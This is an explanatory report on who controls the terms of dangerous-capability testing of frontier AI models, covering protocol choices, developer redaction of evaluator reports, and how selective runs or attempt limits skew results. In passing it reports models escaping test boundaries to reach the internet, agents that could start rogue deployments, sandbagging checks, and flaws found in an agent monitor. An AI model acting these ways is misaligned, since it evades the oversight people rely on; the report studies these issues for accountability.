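# Who sets the terms when AI models are tested for dangerous capabilities

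## What is a test protocol, and which parts of it can a developer influence?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help with a serious cyberattack. The companies that build the most powerful models run these evaluations before release. Outside evaluators also run them, including METR, a nonprofit, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

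Every evaluation follows a test protocol, which is the set of decisions about what the evaluators test, how they test it, how long they spend, what rule they use to judge the result, and what they report. Changing these decisions can turn the same model's result from reassuring to alarming. The developer makes some of them alone and negotiates others with outside evaluators. It has leverage in those negotiations because it controls access to the model, which the evaluators need.

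### How a score reaches a release decision

Developers have tied consequences to these tests by naming thresholds, the levels of capability at which a developer or regulator says a model needs stronger safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an early policy from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. In this first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not have the safeguards ready before a model reached the next level. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy substantially, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on frameworks of this type.

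OpenAI calls its highest cyber threshold "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a stated goal. No laboratory test measures either ability directly. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company therefore runs evaluations as proxies for the real danger, and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a new tier of risk. Staff then weigh those scores with other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and make a "holistic judgment". If the remaining risk is more than OpenAI accepts, it does not deploy the model without further safeguards. OpenAI also makes the final decision itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's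 leadership can approve or reject the recommendations it receives, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

This can cost a developer money and delay its work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI acted because its tests no longer showed that Astra was below the Critical threshold, although nobody had shown that the model had crossed it.

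A test result can support or refute a safety claim, which is a specific statement about a model's safety, such as "this model cannot break into a defended company network on its own". If the model breaks in during the test, the claim is false. If it doesn't, the strength of the evidence depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's best performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. This work is called elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. They allow an easier standard for misuse by people, at least in principle, because evaluators need only get more out of the model than any attacker could.

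### One cyber evaluation, from first contact to publication

Suppose a developer is six weeks from releasing a new model and offers it to an outside institute for a cyber test. The developer has already made a choice by offering the model at all. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that AISI would not get access to new models from either company. AISI has since published tests of OpenAI's latest model, so any gap in access to OpenAI's models was short, but the developers controlled that access.

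The two sides first agree on the risk area. "Cyber" is too broad to test as a whole, so they might include attacks on company networks and leave out industrial control systems. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that a model's performance can vary greatly from one cyber domain to another. The omission therefore matters, because a low score in one domain is poor evidence about the rest.

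The next part of the protocol is the checkpoint, a saved version of a model from one point in its training. Six weeks before launch, the final version does not exist yet, so the developer hands over an earlier one. This is not dishonest, and AISI has itself considered doing most of its testing on early stand-ins, though it thinks the question of how similar they must be to the final version is unsolved.

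The developer also decides whether its safeguards stay on. A commercial model refuses many hacking requests, and separate filters catch others. If these protections stay on, the institute measures what a customer could get from the model, and a refusal could be mistaken for an inability. Turning them off lets the institute measure what the model is able to do. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported testing three OpenAI models on a simulated corporate network with the cyber safeguards disabled, and warned readers that the results did not describe the public product. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

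The institute now builds the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. A break-in can take hundreds of steps, and a model that loses track of the early ones will probably fail. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task it never completes with a simpler harness.

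The institute then fixes the number of attempts and the budget for each, which evaluators usually count in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each on one set of short cyber tasks, and has gone up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute uses the smaller budget to keep results comparable over the years, although this budget understates what current models can do. The cost of a single run is seldom the obstacle. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and the expense came from repeating many runs over many tasks.

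Calendar time is scarcer. AISI estimates that a light automated round takes one to two weeks, including reporting, and that a deep round with human experts takes several weeks. A developer that gives testers access ten days before launch is therefore in effect choosing the light round.

A human comparison group helps the institute interpret the score. The institute may time security professionals on the same tasks, or compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine. It must decide how expert these people should be, whether they may use the internet, and whether to give them an incentive to try hard. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

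To score the test, the institute could count only complete takeovers of the network, or give credit for each stage the model reaches. It could report the best run or the average. Someone also has to decide how to treat successes that came from a flaw in the test rather than from the model's skill. A careful institute names a primary outcome in advance. This is the one result by which readers should judge the study, such as "at least one complete takeover in ten runs".

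The developer then usually decides whether that result crosses the threshold, since the threshold is in its own policy. AISI says it aims to define in advance which results count as crossing a threshold. Without such a definition, a company can conclude from two takeovers in ten that the model is "approaching" the threshold.

The parties also need a stopping rule. The test might end after ten runs, when extra budget no longer improves the score, or when the launch date arrives. It can also be stopped earlier for safety reasons. After models in two outside cyber tests went beyond the intended boundaries and reached the public internet, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it agrees with evaluators on scope, internet access, lowered safeguards and the conditions for stopping. A developer has good reason to want a say in these terms.

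The last part is the right to publish. Many developers ask for a redaction right, an agreed right to remove information from an evaluator's report before publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies on safety, that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Terms are changing as AI companies bring in embedded evaluators, outside evaluators who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a METR team that will publish its results. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry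 it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot as more restrictive than the company's chief executive had promised.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Which way a developer would gain by bending it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk area | Developer and evaluator together | Toward areas where the model is weak |
| Checkpoint | Developer | An earlier, weaker version than the one for release |
| Safeguards on or off | Developer, at the evaluator's request | On, so that refusals look like inability |
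| Harness | Evaluator, with the developer's advice | Simple, with few tools and little memory |
| Number of attempts | Evaluator, within the access it has | Few |
| Compute and time budget | Evaluator for compute; developer for the dates of access | A low token limit and a late start |
| Human comparison group | Evaluator | Highly skilled people with good tools, beside whom the model looks ordinary |
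| Scoring | Evaluator | Credit for complete success only, averaged over all runs |
| Threshold | Developer, in its own policy, sometimes under a law | High, or vague enough to interpret afterwards |
| Stopping rule | Evaluator for the plan; developer through the end of access | An end while the score is still rising |
| Right to publish | Contract between the two | Prior approval and a wide redaction right |

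An evaluator has more control over some decisions in the table than others. An institute can replace a weak harness with a better one, but it cannot produce a later checkpoint, switch off a filter on the developer's servers or extend its own access by a week. When a developer runs the evaluation in-house, as developers routinely do, it makes every decision in the table itself.

### Why a developer may prefer a weak test

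The right-hand column may look strange to readers who know AI companies only from their launch announcements. Those announcements report scores on product benchmarks, the standard tests that buyers use to compare models. Companies compete for the highest scores on these, so they have good reason to supply a strong harness and a generous budget. On a danger test, a high score brings delay, extra security work and perhaps a restricted release, so weak elicitation helps the model pass. Both kinds of test may measure nearly the same skill, since finding a flaw in a program to repair it involves much of the same work as finding one to attack.

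In tests of safeguards, a developer wants its filters to score well, just as it wants its model to score well on a product benchmark. The filters score well when the people attacking them do a poor job, so a half-hearted evaluator suits the developer in these tests too.

This reversal suggests an easy check, which is to compare the conditions used to produce a model's advertised scores with those used in its danger tests. OpenAI has taken a step in that direction by asking evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent, so that no test relies only on a setup weaker than the one customers use.

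A developer with this incentive may not act on it, and the incentive does not always favor the same result. An alarming cyber score also advertises a powerful model, which security firms will pay for. A company that misses a real danger may be held responsible for the damage later. OpenAI published its finding about Astra even though it could have interpreted the same preliminary results as less alarming.

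### Fraud, quiet selection, open negotiation and honest advice

Critics and defenders of developer influence often fail to distinguish between four kinds of behaviour that deserve different responses. A single request could illustrate all four, such as the developer in the example asking the institute to limit each run to two million tokens.

Suppose its engineers have found that this model gains nothing beyond two million, and they send the data with the request. That is honest technical advice, and evaluators want it. AISI says that good testing requires regular technical discussions with the developer, including on elicitation techniques. OpenAI sends evaluators specific guidance on getting the most out of its models. Such guidance tends to raise the danger score, which is against the developer's interest, and that is a reason to trust it. Advice that would lower the score may be just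 as correct, since some tasks are broken and some successes are flukes, but an evaluator should ask for the evidence before acting on it.

Suppose instead that the developer has no such data and only wants a cheaper, faster test. In an open negotiation, the institute objects, the two settle on five million, and the report gives the limit and explains where it came from. If they change the figure halfway through, they record an amendment, which is a dated and explained change to a protocol after the parties have fixed it. Disclosure lets readers discount the result accordingly, but it does not make the terms good, and a veto over publication can still block a report even when everyone knows about the veto.

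In a third version, the developer's own runs show success climbing steeply after two million tokens, and it proposes the limit without disclosing those results. Every number in the eventual report is true, and the report may even state the limit, but readers can't tell that the developer proposed it knowing how it would affect the score. This is called quiet selection, and it also includes running three harnesses and reporting only the lowest score, and outcome switching, which means reporting a different primary outcome from the one named in advance without saying so. Quiet selection doesn't require bad faith, since a team with a launch date may sincerely find the convenient setup more reasonable.

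A developer commits fraud only if it deceives the institute about the facts. For example, it might tell the institute that it tested larger budgets and found no gain when it found a large one, or present a deliberately weakened checkpoint as the release version. The best-known counterpart in the car industry is the defeat device, a part or software that weakens a vehicle's emission controls outside test conditions.

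Quiet selection is harder to catch than fraud, which investigators can prove by finding a contradictory record, or open negotiation, which leaves traces in the report. From outside, it looks like an ordinary judgement about method. A plan dated before the results would expose it. In other fields, researchers deposit such a plan with an outside body before anyone sees the data, a practice called pre-registration. AISI uses the same word for its own practice. It writes and approves its experiments and a draft of the report before it starts work with the model, but leaves the final prompts and settings open because its staff can tune those only once they have access. This plan binds AISI's own team but does not cover what the developer already knew when it proposed the terms.

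## On what terms do outside evaluators test frontier AI models in 2026?

Developers and outside evaluators settle most of these terms in private agreements. The public learns about them mainly from the notes on independence that evaluators attach to their reports and from contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025. Evaluators now see much more of what goes on inside AI companies than they did a year ago, but they can't publish all of it. After METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic in 2026, the company removed most of the best evidence from the public report.

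### Ten days with a nearly finished model

Under the older arrangement, which developers still use, a developer lends an evaluator a nearly finished model shortly before release. The evaluator tests it through an API, which lets outside programs send text to the model and receive its answers, and the developer's system card includes a short summary. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of one such test, on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR tested how well the model could do AI research, because a model that is good at it could speed up the creation of more dangerous successors. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of API access and let it read the model's reasoning. METR ran a small number of tasks, including an open-ended research project and a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

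METR relied less on these tests than on what it already knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It could question this evidence but probably could not have reproduced much of it in ten days. METR took no payment. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR called the assessment preliminary, which seems right.

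Excerpts from OpenAI's contracts require evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing, and they define confidential information very broadly. The definition covers all output from unreleased models, including the evaluator's own work with them, and it counts each saved version of a model separately. An evaluator who tested an early checkpoint therefore can't count on being allowed to publish once the final model launches, since that checkpoint may never be released. A less restrictive excerpt lets researchers publish noncommercial work on generally available versions and ends confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets.

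OpenAI has given outside testers fairly generous access. For GPT-5, it let those working in cybersecurity and biology use versions with and without safeguards. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI offers all its assessors payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result.

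Sometimes outside experts review a developer's tests rather than run their own. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and modify, it trained them further to see how dangerous a hostile user could make them. Few groups outside the large developers could run experiments of that size, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods. They spent several weeks on the review, and their advice changed the final procedure. OpenAI also recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others. It kept control of every decision, but readers can see where it disagreed with its reviewers, which few other arrangements allow.

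OpenAI's right of approval seems to have kept little from readers of METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. Replying to a question on the forum LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato said METR's redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions.

### A pilot that companies could leave silently

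For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI in their own work. METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

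METR assessed companies rather than individual products, and it tied the work to a fixed period instead of a launch. Without a launch deadline, a developer has less to gain from starting late. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but METR sent them a draft as notice one week before publication and made small corrections in response to their comments.

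In return, any company could leave without public notice until it approved the release of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn because it disliked what METR was finding, the public report could look the same. The report therefore covers four companies that were willing to stay, and its conclusions may not apply to the rest of the industry.

METR acknowledged the other weaknesses. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it called subjective, and companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note to readers. METR also wrote that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the design, including the silent exit, and had led it to contest redactions only for fairly strong reasons. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to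 its main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

These admissions make METR's own work look weaker, so it had no reason to invent them. A developer with this kind of influence doesn't need a contract clause, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back will restrain itself. Even so, in May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR especially criticised Anthropic's use of a survey on how people used its model, because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

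### What the developers promised in September 2026

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and said Anthropic would adopt the arrangement without waiting for its competitors.

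Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic added that it was working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with several others. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and reasoning about the risks.

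Gyges thinks this won't work because METR has too few people and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The second objection is hard to answer, at least for now, because METR's access comes from an agreement with the company it examines. A bank supervisor's access comes from the law, so a bank that dislikes the supervisor's findings can't end the visit.

OpenAI set out its own terms on 22 September in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The document lists four areas that OpenAI wants outsiders to examine and seven principles to guide their work. On the same day, OpenAI promised to let outsiders examine its models earlier in their development.

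The first of the four areas is the safety case, a structured argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It combines several safety claims and states their assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risks. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether its staff followed the conditions in the safety case. It also wants them to look for training methods that reward deception or getting around restrictions. It expects to divide this work among several assessors by expertise.

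The second area is safeguards. Assessors would check whether the safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help in cybersecurity or biology, and would try to defeat them with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. OpenAI also wants authorised tests, under realistic conditions, of how its agents behave around access controls and sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

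This is a much wider scope than ten days with a near-final model. The developer still has a large say in the protocol, because it writes the safety case and so chooses the claims the assessors start from. It could fill the case with claims that are true and easy to support. OpenAI says it wants assessors to challenge its assumptions and find risks it has missed, so how well the arrangement works will depend heavily on whether they can add their own questions.

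OpenAI's principles also give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and let developers request redactions. If assessors are free to refuse them, these requests give developers less power than the written approval in the 2025 contracts. Time for fixes is reasonable, because publishing a working method for defeating a safeguard would help attackers. Computer security researchers routinely wait for a repair for the same reason. But the waiting period needs a limit, or a developer could sell a model for months before anyone outside learned what the assessor had found.

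OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research, an evaluator known for testing whether models deceive people, lasts four months. Amodei, by contrast, committed Anthropic to ongoing access. A fixed period isn't necessarily worse, but its end gives the developer a convenient time to change the terms or the evaluator.

### How the terms compare

The terms of METR's work varied considerably in 2026, even across three cases involving the same developer.

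| Engagement | What METR examined | Access and time | Developer's control over the text | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Risks from AI agents inside four companies | Best internal models and non-public information, over a one-month window | Could redact its own information or leave silently, but could not approve the public report | Companies removed some supporting details |
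| Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September | One model's ability to do AI research | Ten business days of API access, plus data and an interview | Could review and edit the summary | METR signed off on the final text |
| Review of a risk report, published in October | Anthropic's case on misalignment, the risk that models act against human intentions | Anthropic's internal report only | Could veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic used neither power |
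| Research speed, August to October | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review gave Anthropic the greatest formal power. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have blocked publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new approach to access, and they expected different terms in future.

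Published reviews can't show that a developer's veto was harmless, because a vetoed review doesn't appear. Ten published reviews would give readers no information about an eleventh that the developer had blocked. A veto can also influence an evaluator's first draft, before the developer has asked for any change.

The terms of the eleven-week assessment were better in this respect, because Anthropic could remove non-public information but not METR's conclusions. METR also had far more information to work with, so there was far more that Anthropic could redact. An evaluator that reads internal forecasts and training data, rather than only sending questions to a model, will base its conclusions on the material the company least wants to publish.

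In January 2026, researchers proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators. At Access Level 1, evaluators have "black-box" access, so they can send inputs to the model and see its outputs, but the developer tells them very little else. Level 2 adds a partial view of how the model works ("grey-box" access) and substantial information about it. At Level 3, evaluators get "white-box" access to the model's inner workings and comprehensive information. The researchers expect wider access to reduce false negatives, in which a test misses a real danger, and to increase trust. It would also create more security risks and more work for both sides, though they think technical measures and safeguards from other industries could probably limit these problems. They believe their levels match the standards of access in the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers.

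The levels give companies, evaluators and lawmakers a common vocabulary, but METR's engagements don't fit them neatly. For Mythos 5.1, METR could read the model's reasoning and received a fair amount of information, which is close to Level 2. In the eleven-week assessment, the information was closer to Level 3, but Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. An evaluator can therefore rank high on information and low on access to the model. The levels also describe only what evaluators may see, so an agreement could meet the highest level and still give the public very little information.

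### How Anthropic redacted METR's assessment

METR's eleven-week assessment is the clearest example so far of deep access combined with heavy redaction. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR described its access as "unprecedented", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The access included measurements from several stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests.

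Partway through, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, which makes it less likely that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, and METR disclosed the change. But Anthropic could still withdraw a question while the work was under way, even though Amodei had promised in September that embedded evaluators would verify the company's commitments.

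METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but disputed whether the models were still below the company's early warning threshold.

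Readers can inspect part of the basis for the main estimate. Scores on Anthropic's index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a statistical uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8 times. Other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 times, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times.

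METR also used evidence other than this index, but much of it is missing from the public version. METR states in the opening note of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions about risk. According to a table METR published, it could give its overall conclusions, the results from the index and its estimate of AI's share in the acceleration, but not key intermediate measurements, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods were improving, or details of its forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

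The missing evidence matters less for the doubling, which readers can debate using the index, than for whether progress will keep accelerating. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the report, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take METR's word on what may be the most important question in the assessment. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

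Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted in a post that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster. Brinsa quotes the post from the Associated Press.

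If AI progress is already dangerously fast, publishing Anthropic's methods for speeding it up could make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and nobody outside the company and METR can tell whether a particular passage was redacted for safety, for profit or for both.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR safety report. Faisal (2026) wrote in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that the company had until 4 December to supply it or explain each redaction.

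Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, its head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information because the material was too sensitive. White gave one general reason for all the redactions. White accepted that they made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was continuing to assess.

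Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for keeping commercial secrets out of a publication, but said this did not prevent Anthropic from showing the report to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic's stated reason only supports withholding the material from the public, and the company had already let METR's staff read it in confidence. Anthropic may worry that a committee would be more likely to leak it than a small team of evaluators, but White did not make that argument. Both of Byrne's letters were requests, which a company can decline. Mowshowitz, who was willing to accept the redactions if they were necessary to get any report, suggested that the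 US Congress use a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence.

### What evaluators can repair by disclosing their limits

The committee knew what to ask for because METR had publicly said what was missing. METR set out its approach to risk assessment in October 2026, and its agreement with Anthropic followed that approach on two points. Anthropic could redact information from the report, including measurements, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

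This right helps keep readers from mistaking partial evidence for the whole case. Without METR's note, readers would have assumed that the conclusion rested only on the benchmark index, and a sceptic might have dismissed it by pointing to the estimate of 1.1 times. Disclosure also lets readers give more weight to the evidence in the October review, which Anthropic left intact, than to the evidence that remains in the November assessment. And it discourages heavy redaction, because the developer may have to defend it in public, as Anthropic did within a month.

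Evaluators can disclose other limits in the same way. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has repaired the ones that affected the working system. Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified the repairs, so readers know the claim comes only from OpenAI.

An evaluator that has seen both the full and redacted versions of a document can also say whether the redactions were fair. METR did this in October 2025 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It judged that the company's public reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately.

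None of this gives readers the missing evidence, so they still can't check METR's reasoning. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence in the November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Brinsa reports that the METR team was not unanimous about the doubling. Another competent evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents, but no other evaluator can read them without Anthropic's permission.

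In September, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An auditor can give a useful verdict without publishing all the evidence if there are settled standards to audit against. Cotra argues that the study of how humans might lose control of AI has no such standards yet, and that researchers can't develop them if they have to rely on opaque judgements. If Cotra is right, the redactions also slow down researchers who are working out how to do the next assessment properly.

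Disclosure is also limited by what the evaluator knows. An evaluator can report that a developer refused a request or removed a page, but not that a document is missing if it never knew the document existed. It may also hesitate to complain about problems it does know about. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

OpenAI's 2025 excerpts also make the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator under such a contract would need the company's permission to tell readers about a veto the company holds. In practice, OpenAI has been more open than this wording requires, since METR attached a note on independence to its GPT-5 report.

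## How can the choice of conditions change a result when nobody cheats?

A developer can report every number truthfully and still get a reassuring verdict on a model that is over the threshold, by choosing which run to report, how many attempts the model gets, how to treat doubtful results and what kind of test to use. Statisticians and economists have studied these choices in psychology, drug approval and the courts, and most of their theory needs only simple arithmetic.

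### Reporting the lowest of several runs

Suppose a model can solve 55% of tasks of a certain kind, such as breaking into small practice networks, and the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards at 50%. The model is over the threshold, but evaluators can only test it on a sample of tasks, say 100, so its score depends partly on luck.

Statisticians measure this luck with the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a score and the true rate. For a true rate p and n tasks, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.55 and n = 100, it is about 5 percentage points, so the threshold is one standard error below the true rate. Scores from many repetitions would roughly form a bell curve, and about 16% of a bell curve lies more than one standard error below its centre. One planned run therefore gives false reassurance about one time in six.

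Now suppose the team does five runs, each on fresh tasks, and reports the lowest score. That score is above the threshold only if all five are. Each run has a 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 chance of scoring above the threshold, so the chance that all five do is 0.84⁵, or 0.42. The reported score is therefore below the threshold 58% of the time. With ten runs, that rises to about 82%. The lowest of five scores averages about 49%, which is under the threshold, and the lowest of ten averages about 47%.

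These figures assume that each run's luck is independent of the others, which is seldom true. If every run uses the same 100 tasks and these happen to be hard, all the scores fall together and the team gains less by choosing among them. The correlation between runs measures this on a scale from 0, where their luck is unrelated, to 1, where the scores always move together. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, give a formula for the best of several correlated scores. It splits each score's luck into a part that all the runs share and a part that belongs to one run. For any given value of the shared part, the runs are independent and their chances can be multiplied as before. The last step is to average over the values the shared part might take. Turned around to find the lowest score, the formula gives these chances of a false reassurance:

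| Number of runs | Independent runs | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 26% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 30% |

Even at a correlation of 0.9 between runs, choosing among ten of them nearly doubles the chance of a wrong verdict. It's also easy to overestimate how alike runs are. Yang and Chen trained several variants of one model and compared their answers to thousands of questions from two benchmarks. The correlation was 0.90 across all the questions but only 0.46 for the combined score. The smaller benchmark supplied 91% of the variation in the combined score, and its result was more subject to luck because it had few questions. The gap depends on the method, since another reasonable way of modelling the luck gave a correlation of 0.92 for the combined score. A developer that defends its choice by saying the runs were nearly identical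 should therefore show this for the score it reported.

On product leaderboards, companies select in the opposite direction and publish their highest score. Yang and Chen cite Meta, which privately tested 27 variants of a model and released the best. They calculate that the best of 27 related variants needs the same extra margin as the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike the variants are. A simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows that a company that tests many variants can overtake a rival whose models are better on average, if the rival submits only one.

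Picking the top entry from a public ranking also favours lucky scores, even when nobody hides anything. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a ranking of 173 systems on 500 programming tasks, where two systems tied for first place with 79.2%. They estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of those times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, their corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

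Larger tests reduce the bias, but slowly. According to Xu and colleagues, it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. With 400 tasks instead of 100, the model in the example would fall below the threshold in about 2% of runs, and the lowest of ten independent runs would fall below it about 20% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to an evaluator who wants an alarming result. If a model's true rate is 45%, the highest of five independent runs is above 50% about 58% of the time.

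### How many attempts the model gets

The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing each task in a set on a single attempt. Its chance of failing ten independent attempts at a task is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so its chance of succeeding at least once is about 65%. In general, if the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

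| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved at least once |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

If the threshold is half the tasks, the model falls below it with a limit of six attempts and above it with a limit of seven. The model is the same in both cases, and chance explains little of the difference. A larger set of tasks would make each figure in the table more precise but would not bring the figures closer together, because each one measures success under a different limit. The protocol determines which limit the evaluators use.

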